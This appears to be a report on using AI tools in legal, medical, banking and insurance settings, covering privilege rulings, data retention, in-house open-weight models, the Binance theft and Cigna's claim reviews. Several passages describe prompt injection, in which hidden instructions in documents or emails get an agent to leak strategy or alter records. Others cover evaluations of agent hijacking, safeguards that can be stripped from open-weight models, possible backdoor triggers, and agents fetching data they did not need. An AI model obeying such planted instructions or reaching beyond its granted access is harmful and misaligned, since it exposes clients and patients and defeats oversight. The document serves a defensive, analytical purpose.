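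The purpose of the exchanges was a closer question. Because Heppner had acted on his own, Rakoff asked whether he wanted legal advice from Claude, not whether he planned to discuss the results with his lawyers. Claude disclaims giving legal advice, and when prosecutors asked, it replied that it wasn't a lawyer and recommended finding one. Heppner later sent the reports to his lawyers, but an unprivileged document doesn't become privileged when a lawyer receives it.

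According to one of the footnotes, even if the information from Heppner's lawyers had been privileged, he would have given up the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic. A client who pastes a lawyer's email into a chatbot for a simpler explanation could therefore lose protection for the advice itself.

The work-product claim failed because Heppner's lawyers had not asked for the reports and the reports did not reflect the lawyers' strategy at the time. Rakoff disagreed with an earlier decision from the same court that protected material a client had prepared without a lawyer's direction.

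The ruling left two questions open. Rakoff wrote that Claude might arguably have worked like a professional acting as the lawyers' agent if Heppner's lawyers had directed him to use it. The confidentiality finding also depended on one privacy policy, so a tool with stricter confidentiality terms might lead to a different result.

### Warner and the later rulings

On the day Rakoff ruled from the bench, a magistrate judge in Michigan decided a similar dispute the other way in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, an employment discrimination case. According to *An Overview of GenAI Issues in the Courtroom*, Sohyon Warner had started with a lawyer but was representing herself when her former employer demanded all documents and information about her use of AI tools in the lawsuit. Warner said that ChatGPT was a drafting tool and that her work with it was protected.

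Judge Anthony Patti agreed. A party loses work-product protection by giving the material to an adversary or making it likely that an adversary will get it, and Patti reasoned that AI programs are "tools, not persons". Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes on Whether AI-Generated Materials Warrant Work Product Protection* quotes his further concern that the opposite rule would "nullify work-product protection in nearly every modern drafting environment".

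The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. Warner had no lawyer to direct her use of ChatGPT, and Patti didn't address attorney-client privilege. Heppner's case was criminal, so the civil Rule 26 didn't apply. But the judges did disagree about typing into a chatbot, which Rakoff treated as telling a third party and Patti treated as using software. Proskauer adds that Patti did not scrutinize ChatGPT's terms of service, though Rakoff had relied heavily on Claude's.

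Later civil rulings have mostly followed Patti on work product. In March, Dominguez Braswell (2026) protected a self-represented employee's work with AI in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*. According to Crowell & Moring's *Crowell Tracker Of Court Rulings On Legal Privilege And Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2026), the court reasoned that using the tool technically discloses information to another company, but an adversary is very unlikely to get it that way. The employee still had to name the tool, because he hadn't shown that the name would reveal anything about his strategy. A New Mexico court adopted the same reasoning in April. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026) calls Heppner's loss on work product surprising.

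A chatbot is still not a lawyer. *AI Privilege*, Charlotin's collection of rulings, includes the case of a Michigan plaintiff without an attorney who had ChatGPT open during her deposition and claimed attorney-client privilege when asked what she was typing. The court ordered her to answer the remaining questions without AI.

In November 2025, a British tribunal went further than Rakoff, remarking that putting client letters into an "open source" tool such as ChatGPT places them on the internet in the public domain and waives privilege. The tribunal was wrong about the technology, because ChatGPT isn't open source and doesn't publish what users type. The tribunal gave Microsoft Copilot as an example of a safe, closed tool, but a law firm, like a hospital, would have to check which version it was using.

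### The case against relying on a privacy policy

In the Lawfare article *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, Curl and Kshirsagar (2026) agree that Heppner should have lost. If he had searched Google for defense strategies, or asked a knowledgeable friend who wasn't a lawyer, the results wouldn't have been privileged either. They think Rakoff should have ruled on that basis without addressing confidentiality.

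Curl and Kshirsagar's main objection is that law firms already keep privileged documents on cloud services whose terms resemble Anthropic's, and courts don't treat this as a waiver if the vendor takes reasonable care. The same company may both store the document and run the model. They also point to a New Jersey case in which an employee who opened personal email on a work computer kept the privilege, despite the employer's monitoring policy. They want courts to ask what the client did and why, and whether the client took reasonable steps to keep the material private.

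The comparison with cloud storage is persuasive for a service that only stores and processes the text. It is weaker if the provider also trains a model on the text, because the model can sometimes reproduce parts of its training data and nobody can reliably remove a single document from it. Curl and Kshirsagar acknowledge this difference and consider its effect on privilege an open question.

They also worry about which clients would lose the privilege. A client who pays $50 to $150 an hour for a human interpreter keeps it when talking to a lawyer, but under Rakoff's reasoning, a client who uses a free AI translator may lose it because of terms that almost nobody reads. Work-product protection doesn't help someone who wants to understand a contract or a tax bill and doesn't expect a lawsuit.

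Rakoff's opinion doesn't bind other judges, and his confidentiality finding wasn't needed for the result, so later courts can easily decline to follow it. But a lawyer advising a client today can't count on that. The cautious course is to assume that a judge will read the provider's terms, and to buy a tool whose terms support a claim of confidentiality.

### Kovel and the lawyer's helper

Rakoff's remark about direction by counsel refers to *United States v. Kovel*, a 1961 decision of the federal appeals court for New York. Louis Kovel, an accountant at a tax law firm, had refused to tell a grand jury about his conversations with a client. The court compared an accountant to an interpreter. An interpreter's presence doesn't destroy the privilege when a client speaks only a foreign language, and a lawyer may likewise need an accountant to understand a complicated tax story. What the client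 tells the accountant can therefore be privileged if it is confidential and meant to help the client get legal advice from the lawyer. It isn't privileged if the client wants the accountant's own advice.

Courts have kept this exception fairly narrow. In *United States v. Adlman* (1995), the same court rejected a privilege claim involving an accounting firm, partly because few records from the time showed that the firm was helping the lawyer rather than doing its usual work for the client. In *United States v. Ackert* (1999), it refused to protect a lawyer's talks with an investment banker because the banker supplied new information rather than translating what the client had said.

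If courts apply these cases to AI, privilege will depend on what the tool does as well as on its contract. A tool that arranges the biscuit company's emails into a timeline for the lawyer resembles Kovel's interpreter, but one that tells the manager that nine days was probably negligent fits the exception badly because it is giving its own advice. A law firm that offers clients an AI tool therefore has a reason to make it collect facts, send them to the lawyer and decline to answer legal questions. Clients will find such a tool less useful, but it will also be less likely to give them bad advice.

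Adlman suggests that the lawyer should put the instruction in writing before the client starts. Morgan Lewis' *When AI Meets Privilege* (2026) similarly recommends documentation practices that support privilege claims. But a law firm could easily create a document for the judge without supervising anything, by sending every client a standard sentence authorizing the use of AI and never looking at the results. No court has yet had to decide how much supervision is enough.

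### Enterprise contracts and the ABA's advice

A lawyer's own use of AI also involves the duty of confidentiality. The American Bar Association (ABA), whose model rules most states follow in some form, addressed this duty in Formal Opinion 512 in July 2024. The opinion, which is advisory, tells lawyers to learn how a tool will use client information before they enter any, by reading its terms or asking someone who understands them. If the tool learns from what users enter, the lawyer needs the client's informed consent, and a general sentence in the engagement letter isn't enough.

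Getting that consent from every client is a nuisance, so most lawyers would rather buy a tool that doesn't train on their data. Vendors can promise this in an enterprise contract, along with limits on who sees the data. Courts have started to ask for similar terms when litigants want to use AI on each other's documents. According to Charlotin, the order in the Colorado case allows a party to put confidential material into a mainstream AI platform only if the provider is barred from training on it, discloses it only as necessary and allows its deletion. In another case, a Kansas court allowed closed AI tools but barred open ones from all the material the parties exchanged, largely because nobody could get the data back.

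These contracts reduce a real risk, since a provider that doesn't train on the biscuit company's emails can't release a model that repeats them. But a lawyer usually can't check that the provider is keeping its promise not to train on them.

### A separate workspace for each client matter

Opinion 512 also warns that even a tool used by only one law firm may give a lawyer working for one client information about another, if the tool learns from every client's documents. Law firms already restrict who can open which files, particularly when two clients have conflicting interests, and an agent with access to the whole document system would bypass those restrictions.

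The remedy is to give the agent a separate workspace for each client matter, with its own files, memory and credentials. An agent preparing the biscuit company's defense could then open only that case's documents.

The separation also limits the damage from prompt injection. Litigation is unusually exposed to this attack because an agent may review thousands of pages written by the opposing side. If one document contains a hidden instruction to email the defense strategy to an outside address, the agent might obey. A separate workspace would protect other clients' secrets but not that strategy, so the firm should also remove the agent's ability to send email. Federal Rule of Evidence 502(b) can preserve the privilege after an accidental disclosure in a federal case, but only if the client's side took reasonable steps to prevent it, and these safeguards would help show that it did.

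In December 2026, a Kansas court treated an AI agent's access to a folder as submission of the files in it. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) describes the trademark case, in which Alan Tillman, who had no lawyer, received confidential files from Airbnb. A protective order required him to certify certain safeguards in writing before submitting such files to an AI tool. Tillman kept them on his own drive, in a folder that OpenAI's Codex agent could open, and told Airbnb's lawyers that he had uploaded nothing.

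The judge, Jennifer Wieland, found that giving the agent access to confidential material counted as submitting it. This makes technical sense, because an agent that runs on a cloud model has to send a file's text to the provider to read it. Tillman conceded that the agent had reviewed an expert's report. Wieland barred him from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material and ordered him to move it where the agent could not access it, but she refused to ban AI from the whole case.

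The ruling interprets one protective order and isn't about privilege. Still, a lawyer who gives an agent a folder should expect a court to consider the folder's contents as well as what the lawyer deliberately sends.

### What zero data retention removes

Tillman also told Airbnb that he could erase his own folder but could not "independently certify" what the provider kept in its systems and backups. Zero data retention is meant to solve this problem.

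A conversation doesn't have to be stored after the model answers. The provider's computers hold the text in working memory while the model generates a reply. Copies last longer because the provider has chosen to keep them, perhaps to display old chats, look for misuse or train later models. Under zero data retention, the provider agrees not to store prompts and outputs once the model has answered, so it gives up records it could have used to spot misuse. Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, notes that the exceptions to zero data retention vary between providers and services, so the lawyer still has to read the contract.

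A model provider's promise to store nothing covers less than it seems to when the tool is an agent. An agent that takes 40 steps to write a memo needs its notes and earlier results kept between steps. If the provider doesn't store them, the law firm's software does, and it resends the relevant parts at each step. The provider's contract also doesn't cover the agent's other tools, as with the hospital agent's web search, so a legal search service might keep the query "liability for nine-day peanut recall" under the firm's account.

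The copyright lawsuit that the New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI showed the difference between deleting data later and never storing it. OpenAI normally removed deleted ChatGPT conversations within 30 days, but in May 2025 a magistrate judge ordered it to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. For several months, deleting a chat only hid it from the user. The order didn't affect business customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had no logs of their conversations to preserve. It also excluded ChatGPT Enterprise.

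OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended that September. In January 2026 another judge upheld an order requiring OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million de-identified conversations, finding that users had no substantial privacy interest in chats they had voluntarily disclosed to the company. Rakoff quoted that finding against Heppner six weeks later.

### One question through three tools

The biscuit company's manager wants to know whether the nine-day delay could make the company lose a lawsuit. The table shows how the choice of tool affects the answer's legal protection, assuming the company already expects to be sued.

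| How the manager gets an answer | Fairly settled | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Asks a consumer chatbot, without telling the lawyer | The chatbot isn't a lawyer, and forwarding the chat later doesn't make it privileged | Whether work-product protection applies, and whether the provider's terms matter |
| Uses the law firm's tool because the lawyer asked for a timeline | The manager's direct messages to the lawyer can be privileged | Whether Kovel extends to software, and how closely the lawyer must supervise it |
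| Emails the lawyer, who gives the question to an agent | The email is privileged, and the lawyer's own analysis is work product | Whether a weak contract with the provider could forfeit either protection |

In the first example, the manager might type, "We knew on Monday but the boss wanted to wait for the quarterly results." An opponent who obtained the chat would have that statement in writing. Warner and Morgan might help the company avoid handing it over, since Rule 26 covers documents that a party prepares for itself. But both rulings involved people without lawyers, and a judge could reasonably treat a company with a legal department differently.

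The second design is much easier to defend because the lawyer directed the work and the contract promises confidentiality, which answers both of Rakoff's objections that a client can address. That conclusion is still an inference from what Rakoff left open. The National Law Review described a represented party's use of an enterprise tool as the most important situation the early rulings hadn't decided. The manager could also defeat the privilege claim by asking the tool for its own legal opinion or forwarding its answers to a supplier.

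The third design has the most support. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), a California federal court treated prompts that lawyers had written for ChatGPT as opinion work product, because they reflected the lawyers' thinking about the case. But a testifying expert has to disclose the basis for an opinion, and a federal judge has held that this includes the prompts the expert's team used to choose which documents she would read. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports that nobody in that case had kept a complete record of the prompts.

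### Deleting records and keeping them

Companies fear having too many records as well as too few, which was that expert's problem. Sidley Austin's *When the Meeting Minutes and the AI Transcript Don’t Match* (2026) describes a Delaware case in which AI transcripts of board meetings became a second account alongside the official minutes. A transcript can preserve a careless remark that the minutes would have left out, and some lawyers will conclude that not recording at all is safer.

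On December 3, 2026, the Justice Department gave companies a reason to keep records of their AI use. A memo from the attorney general directs prosecutors who are assessing a company's compliance program to ask whether its records "permit a reliable account" of what people told an AI system and what the system did. It also directs them to examine whether a choice of zero data retention is reasonable. According to Robinson, prosecutors should also ask whether independent staff can reconstruct an agent's actions across several systems, and whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, notes that the memo doesn't create new legal obligations or require a particular way of keeping records. But prosecutors consider compliance programs when they decide whether to charge a company, so its lawyers will probably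 take the questions seriously.

Zero data retention can therefore help with one requirement and hurt with another. It strengthens a claim that the biscuit company kept its legal questions confidential. But if an agent also sent the recall notices and the company has no log of its own, it may be impossible to establish why one supermarket never received its notice.

The conflict is partly a misunderstanding, because privilege doesn't require anyone to destroy records. Law firms have long kept privileged memos on file. A company that expects a lawsuit must generally preserve relevant evidence, even if it can later withhold the privileged parts. The main risks are copies held by outsiders and the company's own records that turn out not to be privileged.

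A sensible compromise is for the model's provider to store nothing while the law firm or company keeps the log in the same workspace as the case. The firm or company could then follow the payment card Council's advice to log prompts and reasoning and still have zero data retention at the provider, but it would have to protect the log itself.

Like the hospital, the company can keep a list of the agent's actions that refers to documents by number without copying their contents. A fingerprint of each document would let an investigator confirm which version the agent read. The company can keep the full text of prompts and answers in a second record, under the lawyer's control, and delete it sooner, suspending deletion when a lawsuit or investigation becomes likely. If the lawyer's agent opened 50 of 40,000 documents, the choice of those 50 could reveal the defense strategy, so the lawyer should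 claim protection for the list of actions too.

Companies also need to keep legal work separate from ordinary business. The agent that sends recall notices or orders flour isn't seeking legal advice, and copying a lawyer on its messages won't make them privileged. The company has little to gain from deleting this agent's log and a good deal to lose, so it should keep a full one. The lawyer's research agent can't send anything or spend money, so the company has fewer actions to account for and more confidential material to protect. The two agents therefore need different retention settings, even though a single setting would be easier for the IT department.

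### Confidential answers can still be wrong

Privilege does not make legal advice correct. A lawyer's agent could run in a separate workspace, under an excellent contract with no data retained, and still misread the law on recalls. If the biscuit company relied on that advice, it would make a bad decision even though the contract had protected its secret.

Under Opinion 512, a lawyer's duty of competence includes checking an AI tool's output, and how much checking is needed depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarize a large set of contracts may not need to read them all if earlier tests on a smaller set showed that the summaries were accurate. The size of that test matters, as it did for the bank's invoices. After 100 test summaries without an error, a set of 2,000 could still contain about 60 inaccurate ones. That might be acceptable for a first look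 at the contracts, but not for a promise to a buyer that none of them contains a penalty clause.

In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The other side had looked for the cases and couldn't find them. A privileged memo doesn't get that check because the other side doesn't see it. If the agent invents a case about peanut recalls and the lawyer doesn't look it up, the manager may rely on it for years.

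## In-house deployment: what it protects and what it leaves exposed

A law firm that doubts a provider's promise to delete its prompts can instead run its agent on computers the firm controls, using an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Banks and hospitals can do the same. HIPAA allows cloud vendors that sign the right contract, and PCI DSS doesn't require merchants to run their own models, so a firm that chooses in-house deployment usually has another reason. One is that "our data never leaves our systems" is easy to explain to a client or an auditor, and fairly easy to check. But an agent can still do a lot of damage even if no data leaves the firm's systems.

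### Four ways to host a model

With a contracted cloud service, the firm's software sends each prompt to the model provider's servers. In a private cloud, the firm rents computers from a cloud company, closes them off from other customers and runs the model there. A firm can also run an open-weight model on servers in its own building. The strictest arrangement is an air-gapped system, which has no connection to outside networks, so staff must bring in data and updates on a drive.

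| Arrangement | Who can see the data | Who controls updates | Who can switch the agent off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted cloud service | The firm and, within the contract's limits, the provider | The provider, which eventually retires old versions | The firm or the provider |
| Private cloud | The firm, though the cloud company still owns the machines | The firm, if it holds the model's parameters | The firm, or the cloud company by closing the account |
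| Open-weight model on the firm's own servers | The firm and any contractor with administrator access | The firm | The firm |
| Air-gapped system | Only people with access to the isolated network | The firm, by hand | Only someone who can reach the isolated network |

The private cloud is the least clear-cut of these, because some vendors install a closed model in a customer's cloud and keep control of its updates. The firm therefore has to ask who holds the parameters as well as where the computers are.

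Switching off an agent also requires stopping any actions it has already started. If the refund agent has queued 40 payments, they will still go out after the model stops unless staff cancel them or revoke the agent's payment credentials. The shop needs its own way to do this, whether the model runs in the cloud or on an in-house server.

### A security assessor that keeps its model in the office

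atsec, a firm that assesses companies against PCI DSS, runs some of its AI on its own premises. Yan Liu, a consultant there, told the PCI Security Standards Council that the firm is building tools on computers in its offices, with models such as Llama, Meta's open-weight family. Liu reports better efficiency and quality in preparing tests, managing projects and writing reports.

The main pressure on atsec comes from the nondisclosure agreements it signs with customers. Liu says the terms of AI tools usually let vendors store what users type and train on it. atsec therefore keeps customers' confidential data out of public AI tools, even those it has licensed commercially from suppliers it trusts. It also disables the AI features built into other software, because it can be unclear whether they run on the laptop or send the text elsewhere.

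Liu also warns that questions containing only public information can together reveal a customer's possible weakness. Suppose an assessor asks an outside chatbot how to configure a particular firewall and later asks it for a script to carry out a particular attack. Together, the questions suggest that one of atsec's customers has that firewall and may be open to that attack. A filter that removes names and card numbers would miss this. An in-house model avoids the problem because no outsider sees either question.

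The ban on commercial tools is stricter than confidentiality seems to require, but customers who hired atsec to find their security holes may not want it to rely on a vendor's promises.

Liu doesn't give figures for what the system costs or how much capability atsec gives up by using it. The firm is still adding document search and extra training to make the model more accurate on cryptography standards, and employees have to review everything the AI produces. A stronger cloud model might need less preparation, but employees would probably still have to review its work just as much.

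For most firms, the cost per task of an in-house model depends on how busy they can keep the machines. Suppose a hospital pays $30 an hour to rent a server that can run a large open-weight model. Running it all year costs about $263,000, not counting staff and a backup server. If the agent writes 100 discharge summaries a day, each costs about $7.20. If the hospital finds another 5,000 tasks a day for the same server, the cost falls to about 14 cents per task. A cloud provider can share its machines among many customers, so a small clinic would probably pay much less there.

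### What a firm gains

The clearest gain from in-house deployment is that no model vendor holds the data. A breach of the vendor's servers won't expose a patient's discharge summary, but a breach of the hospital's servers may, so the gain depends on whether the hospital protects its servers as well as the vendor would have. A large vendor is a more attractive target than a small clinic, but it also has far more security staff.

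A firm that hosts its model in-house still has its other duties. For example, if a shop's agent reads card numbers, the shop now has to secure the model's server to PCI DSS standards itself.

A bank may benefit more from keeping one version of the model, because it then doesn't have to repeat its tests on a provider's schedule. With an open-weight model, the bank can use the same file for years. It can also use a fingerprint of the file to show an examiner that the model in use is the one it tested.

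The bank also has to keep the agent's instructions, tools and settings fixed. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, saw the effect of such a change in July, when it evaluated an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that scores on mathematics tests were 5% to 10% lower without a prompt Z.ai had supplied. CAISI also ran a compressed version of the model and reproduced some of Z.ai's own results to check that compression hadn't made it much worse.

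A fixed version keeps its faults too. If someone publishes an attack that works on the model, it will keep working until the bank adds a defense or replaces the model and tests again. Attackers can also download the same open-weight model and try thousands of hidden instructions on their own computers before they send the bank an invoice. With a closed model, they would have to practice through the provider's service, where somebody might notice.

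In-house hosting also makes it easier to block outbound connections. If the hospital's server can reach only the patient record system, a hidden instruction to send the captain's record to an outside address will fail even if the model follows it. A hospital that uses a cloud model can block most destinations, but it has to leave the connection to the provider open.

This is a strong control where the agent's job allows it. It suits an agent that drafts discharge summaries much better than it suits the refund agent, which has to answer customers' emails and could still leak data in a reply.

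### Attacks that work on any server

Prompt injection comes in with the material an agent reads, so it works wherever the model runs. Even if a hospital's system is air-gapped, staff still have to load referral letters onto it, and one of those letters could contain a hidden instruction. The agent can't email a stranger, but it might write the wrong dose of apixaban into a patient's record. It might also copy another patient's diagnosis into the summary that a nurse prints and hands to the patient.

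The same goes for permissions. A firm may give an in-house agent more access than it would give a cloud one, because opening every folder to it seems harmless when no data leaves the firm. At a law firm, that access would undo the separation between client matters. Liu makes a similar point about atsec's own tools, which still need to keep projects separate and give each user only the access the work requires.

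Hosting doesn't make an answer correct either. If the in-house model is weaker than a cloud one, it may make mistakes more often.

### The Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, after using one of the company's AI tools to get closer to the money. According to Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool* (2026), the preparations began in June, when an engineer on the wallet team searched the web for a popular AI coding tool and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing software. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials. By then the attackers knew the engineer's role and which colleagues worked on the wallets.

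Constantin (2026) reports in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that in September a fake recruiter contacted another engineer, who was looking for a new job. After several interviews, including a video call with a supposed chief executive, the engineer downloaded a coding test that contained malware. On October 20 the attackers used the engineer's computer and the internal AI tool to gain control of systems that two wallet developers used.

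Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs transfers from Binance's wallets. Within four minutes they had taken 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP from five wallets, and then moved on to bitcoin and other coins. By November 3, Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets.

It isn't clear where the AI tool's model ran. Constantin and Slashdot call the tool internal, and The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* refers to Binance's own AI models. But a company can build an internal tool on a model that runs on a provider's servers. None of the three articles explains how the attackers used the tool. They may have hijacked it with hidden instructions or simply typed requests into it from an engineer's computer.

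The theft therefore isn't evidence of whether in-house models are safer than cloud ones. But it shows that restricting a tool to employees offers little protection once an attacker controls an employee's computer, because the tool may accept the attacker's requests as the employee's.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post that only the AI tool was new and that the rest of the attack relied on familiar weaknesses, including reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software. Cybore sells software that detects suspicious activity on video calls, but his explanation doesn't particularly favor that product. If Segal is right about the permission, a narrower one might have stopped the script wherever the AI tool was hosted. An hourly limit on how much the wallets could release might also have stopped it, as long as the attackers couldn't change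 the limit.

Binance has since rebuilt both the wallet system and the AI tool. Bulusu (2026) reports in *Binance taps Google’s Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach* that Binance has hired Mandiant and two other companies to review its security. If Binance publishes their findings, they may explain what the tool contributed to the breach.

### How open-weight models compare with closed ones

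Most leading closed models are available only through their developers or large cloud companies, so a firm that wants full control usually has to use an open-weight model. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when Z.ai released it in June 2026. Its overall ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
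|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting a program in another programming language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| Fixing reported software bugs | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| High school competition mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 |

GLM-5.2 did about as well as the closed models on exam questions but fell behind on software. The gap was widest on a test of rewriting programs, which CAISI built and kept private, so developers couldn't have trained their models on the answers. An agent's work is usually more like these software tasks than an exam, because it takes many steps and an early mistake can spoil the later ones. Still, a model that is six months behind may be good enough to read a bank's invoices, and the bank can find out by testing it on them.

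Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 a month later. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American testing bodies, covers only the model's hacking ability. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, according to TechInformed. GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading US models averaged 28.5. The later steps are harder, so the gap in ability is probably larger than these numbers suggest. Developers have released newer models of both kinds since July, so the gap may have changed.

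Both models come from Chinese companies, which could be awkward for a US bank whose examiners are asking about Chinese technology. Hosting the models in-house addresses part of that concern, because a file of parameters can't send data to anyone by itself. But a developer could still have trained a model to behave differently when its input contains a certain phrase, and ordinary testing could easily miss that.

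Open-weight models used to have a poor record on agent hijacking (prompt injection against agents). In 2025 CAISI found DeepSeek's models more vulnerable to it than leading US models. GLM-5.2 did better in a CAISI test that put each model in charge of a simulated office and planted malicious instructions in its email, calendar and documents. CAISI started with 31 publicly available attacks and used whichever worked best on each model, but none of them hijacked GLM-5.2.

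CAISI then used software to search for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed US models. This result is probably the more useful one for a bank, since a thief who wants $88,000 has a reason to keep trying. The search covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering the instructions, so the ranking could change with a different task.

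Tests by the security company F5 were less favorable to GLM-5.2. F5 scores models on their resistance to common prompt injections and jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model break its rules. In July, GLM-5.2 scored 46.58, far below the open-weight Qwen3.5 at 81.13 and Claude Sonnet 5 at 93.08. The results may differ partly because F5 measures whether a model produces harmful or forbidden text, whereas CAISI measured whether an agent carried out an attacker's task, and a model could do well on one test and badly on the other. CAISI's test is more relevant to an agent that moves money.

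An agent can also misuse its access without being hijacked. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, was among the models that fetched unneeded identifiers in the hospital tests described earlier. A hospital that replaced a closed model with an open-weight one to protect privacy could end up with an agent that reads more than it should.

### Without a provider watching

Cloud providers often run software around a model to block dangerous requests, and may suspend customers who misuse it. A firm that downloads a model has no such safeguards unless it builds them. In CAISI's hijacking tests, the closed models ran with their providers' additional safeguards, while the open-weight models ran without any, as they would by default on a firm's own server. Some of the closed models' advantage may therefore come from those safeguards. If so, a firm could narrow the gap by adding its own.

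The developer's training also provides weaker protection in-house. CAISI notes that people who host an open-weight model can get around its safeguards, for example by altering the model so it no longer refuses requests. Often they wouldn't need to, because the model wouldn't refuse anyway. GLM-5.2 refused none of ten tasks that involved developing software attacks, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 helped with such work without objecting.

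According to TechInformed, the two agencies concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access. An in-house coding agent already has that access. If a dishonest employee or an intruder told it to look for weaknesses in the firm's network, no outside provider would see the request.

A provider can also withdraw a faulty model. If it discovers that a new version approves duplicate invoices, it can return every customer to the old version within hours. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but can't recall downloaded copies. The bank has to learn of the fault, then obtain, test and install the correction, and until then its agent may keep paying invoices twice. But no provider can take away the bank's copy or change it without warning.

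The usual reply is that a firm can monitor its own agent more closely than any provider could, and this is true in one important way. A provider may see only a request to pay $7,500 to a certain account, with no way of knowing that the supplier has used a different account for ten years. The bank can check the payment against its supplier records and see what the payment tool did afterward. Provider monitoring also requires people or software to examine the prompts, which many in-house customers want to avoid. A law firm that has bought zero data retention has already given up part of the provider's monitoring.

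But a provider can see patterns across its customers. Suppose a criminal sends the same hidden instruction to 2,000 companies, one email each, and 500 of them use the same cloud model. If the provider examines prompts, it has 500 chances to notice the attack and can then protect all its customers. A company that runs its own model has one chance. It can partly make up for this by subscribing to warnings from security companies, but those may arrive after the email.

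Close monitoring also needs people who can act on what they find. Binance spotted the infected computer in June and replaced it promptly, yet the attackers came back through another engineer. They then controlled the wallet developers' systems for nine days before the theft. A large bank with security staff on duty all night can probably replace much of what a provider does. A clinic with three doctors and a part-time IT contractor would have trouble doing so, and is probably safer with a cloud service under a business associate agreement and tight limits on what the agent can do.

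## Human sign-off: insurance denials and the limits of review

Under human sign-off, a named person approves an agent's output or action before it takes effect. A clinic that can't monitor its agent all night, for example, can still have a doctor approve everything the agent writes. Regulators like sign-off because it makes someone accountable for the decision. Whether it also prevents mistakes depends on what that person does before approving. In the best-known dispute about this, a health insurer's doctors allegedly did almost nothing before signing off.

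### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how the insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". It is far simpler than an AI agent. Cigna made a list of the tests and procedures it would accept for particular illnesses, and software compared claims with the list. If a test didn't match the diagnosis, the software marked the claim for denial and sent it to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims.

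According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director rejected 121,000. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that submitting 50 denials took 10 seconds, and other former employees confirmed that the doctors didn't open patients' files.

Doctors spend about 100 hours on 300,000 denials at 1.2 seconds each. Spending five minutes on each would take 25,000 hours, or roughly 75 doctors working full time for the two months. An ordinary medical review could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of these claims were worth, so Cigna used to pay them without reviewing them. Signing denials in batches made it worthwhile to refuse the claims. In 2014 Cigna estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million,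 or about $135 per denial.

Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal, so appeals would reveal few of the mistakes. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed after Cigna refused to cover his $350 blood test, which had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency. An independent reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

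Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It told ProPublica that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, that its doctors do examine claims, and that because the review comes after the care, nobody loses treatment. Cigna's lawyers also dispute the 1.2-second figure in a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025). They write that medical directors considered the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim.

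Even on that account, the doctors worked from much the same information as the software. A doctor who sees only a diagnosis code and a procedure can confirm that they don't match, but can't find out that the patient had a good reason for the test.

### What the lawsuit has settled so far

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors made the denials. Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected the argument in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He found that Cigna was in effect reading the plan to let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", which conflicted with the plan's plain language. He added that,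 as alleged, doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request couldn't even provide oversight.

At that stage Drozd had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, so nobody has yet established how Cigna's doctors worked. He also dismissed the patients' claims for unpaid benefits because they hadn't identified plan terms that covered their tests. Three of the six patients couldn't pursue the other claims because they failed to rebut Cigna's evidence that PxDx hadn't handled their cases.

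A denial letter carries a doctor's name whether the doctor spent one second or ten minutes on the claim, and the records that would show which belong to the insurer. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* describes this as a common difficulty for patients.

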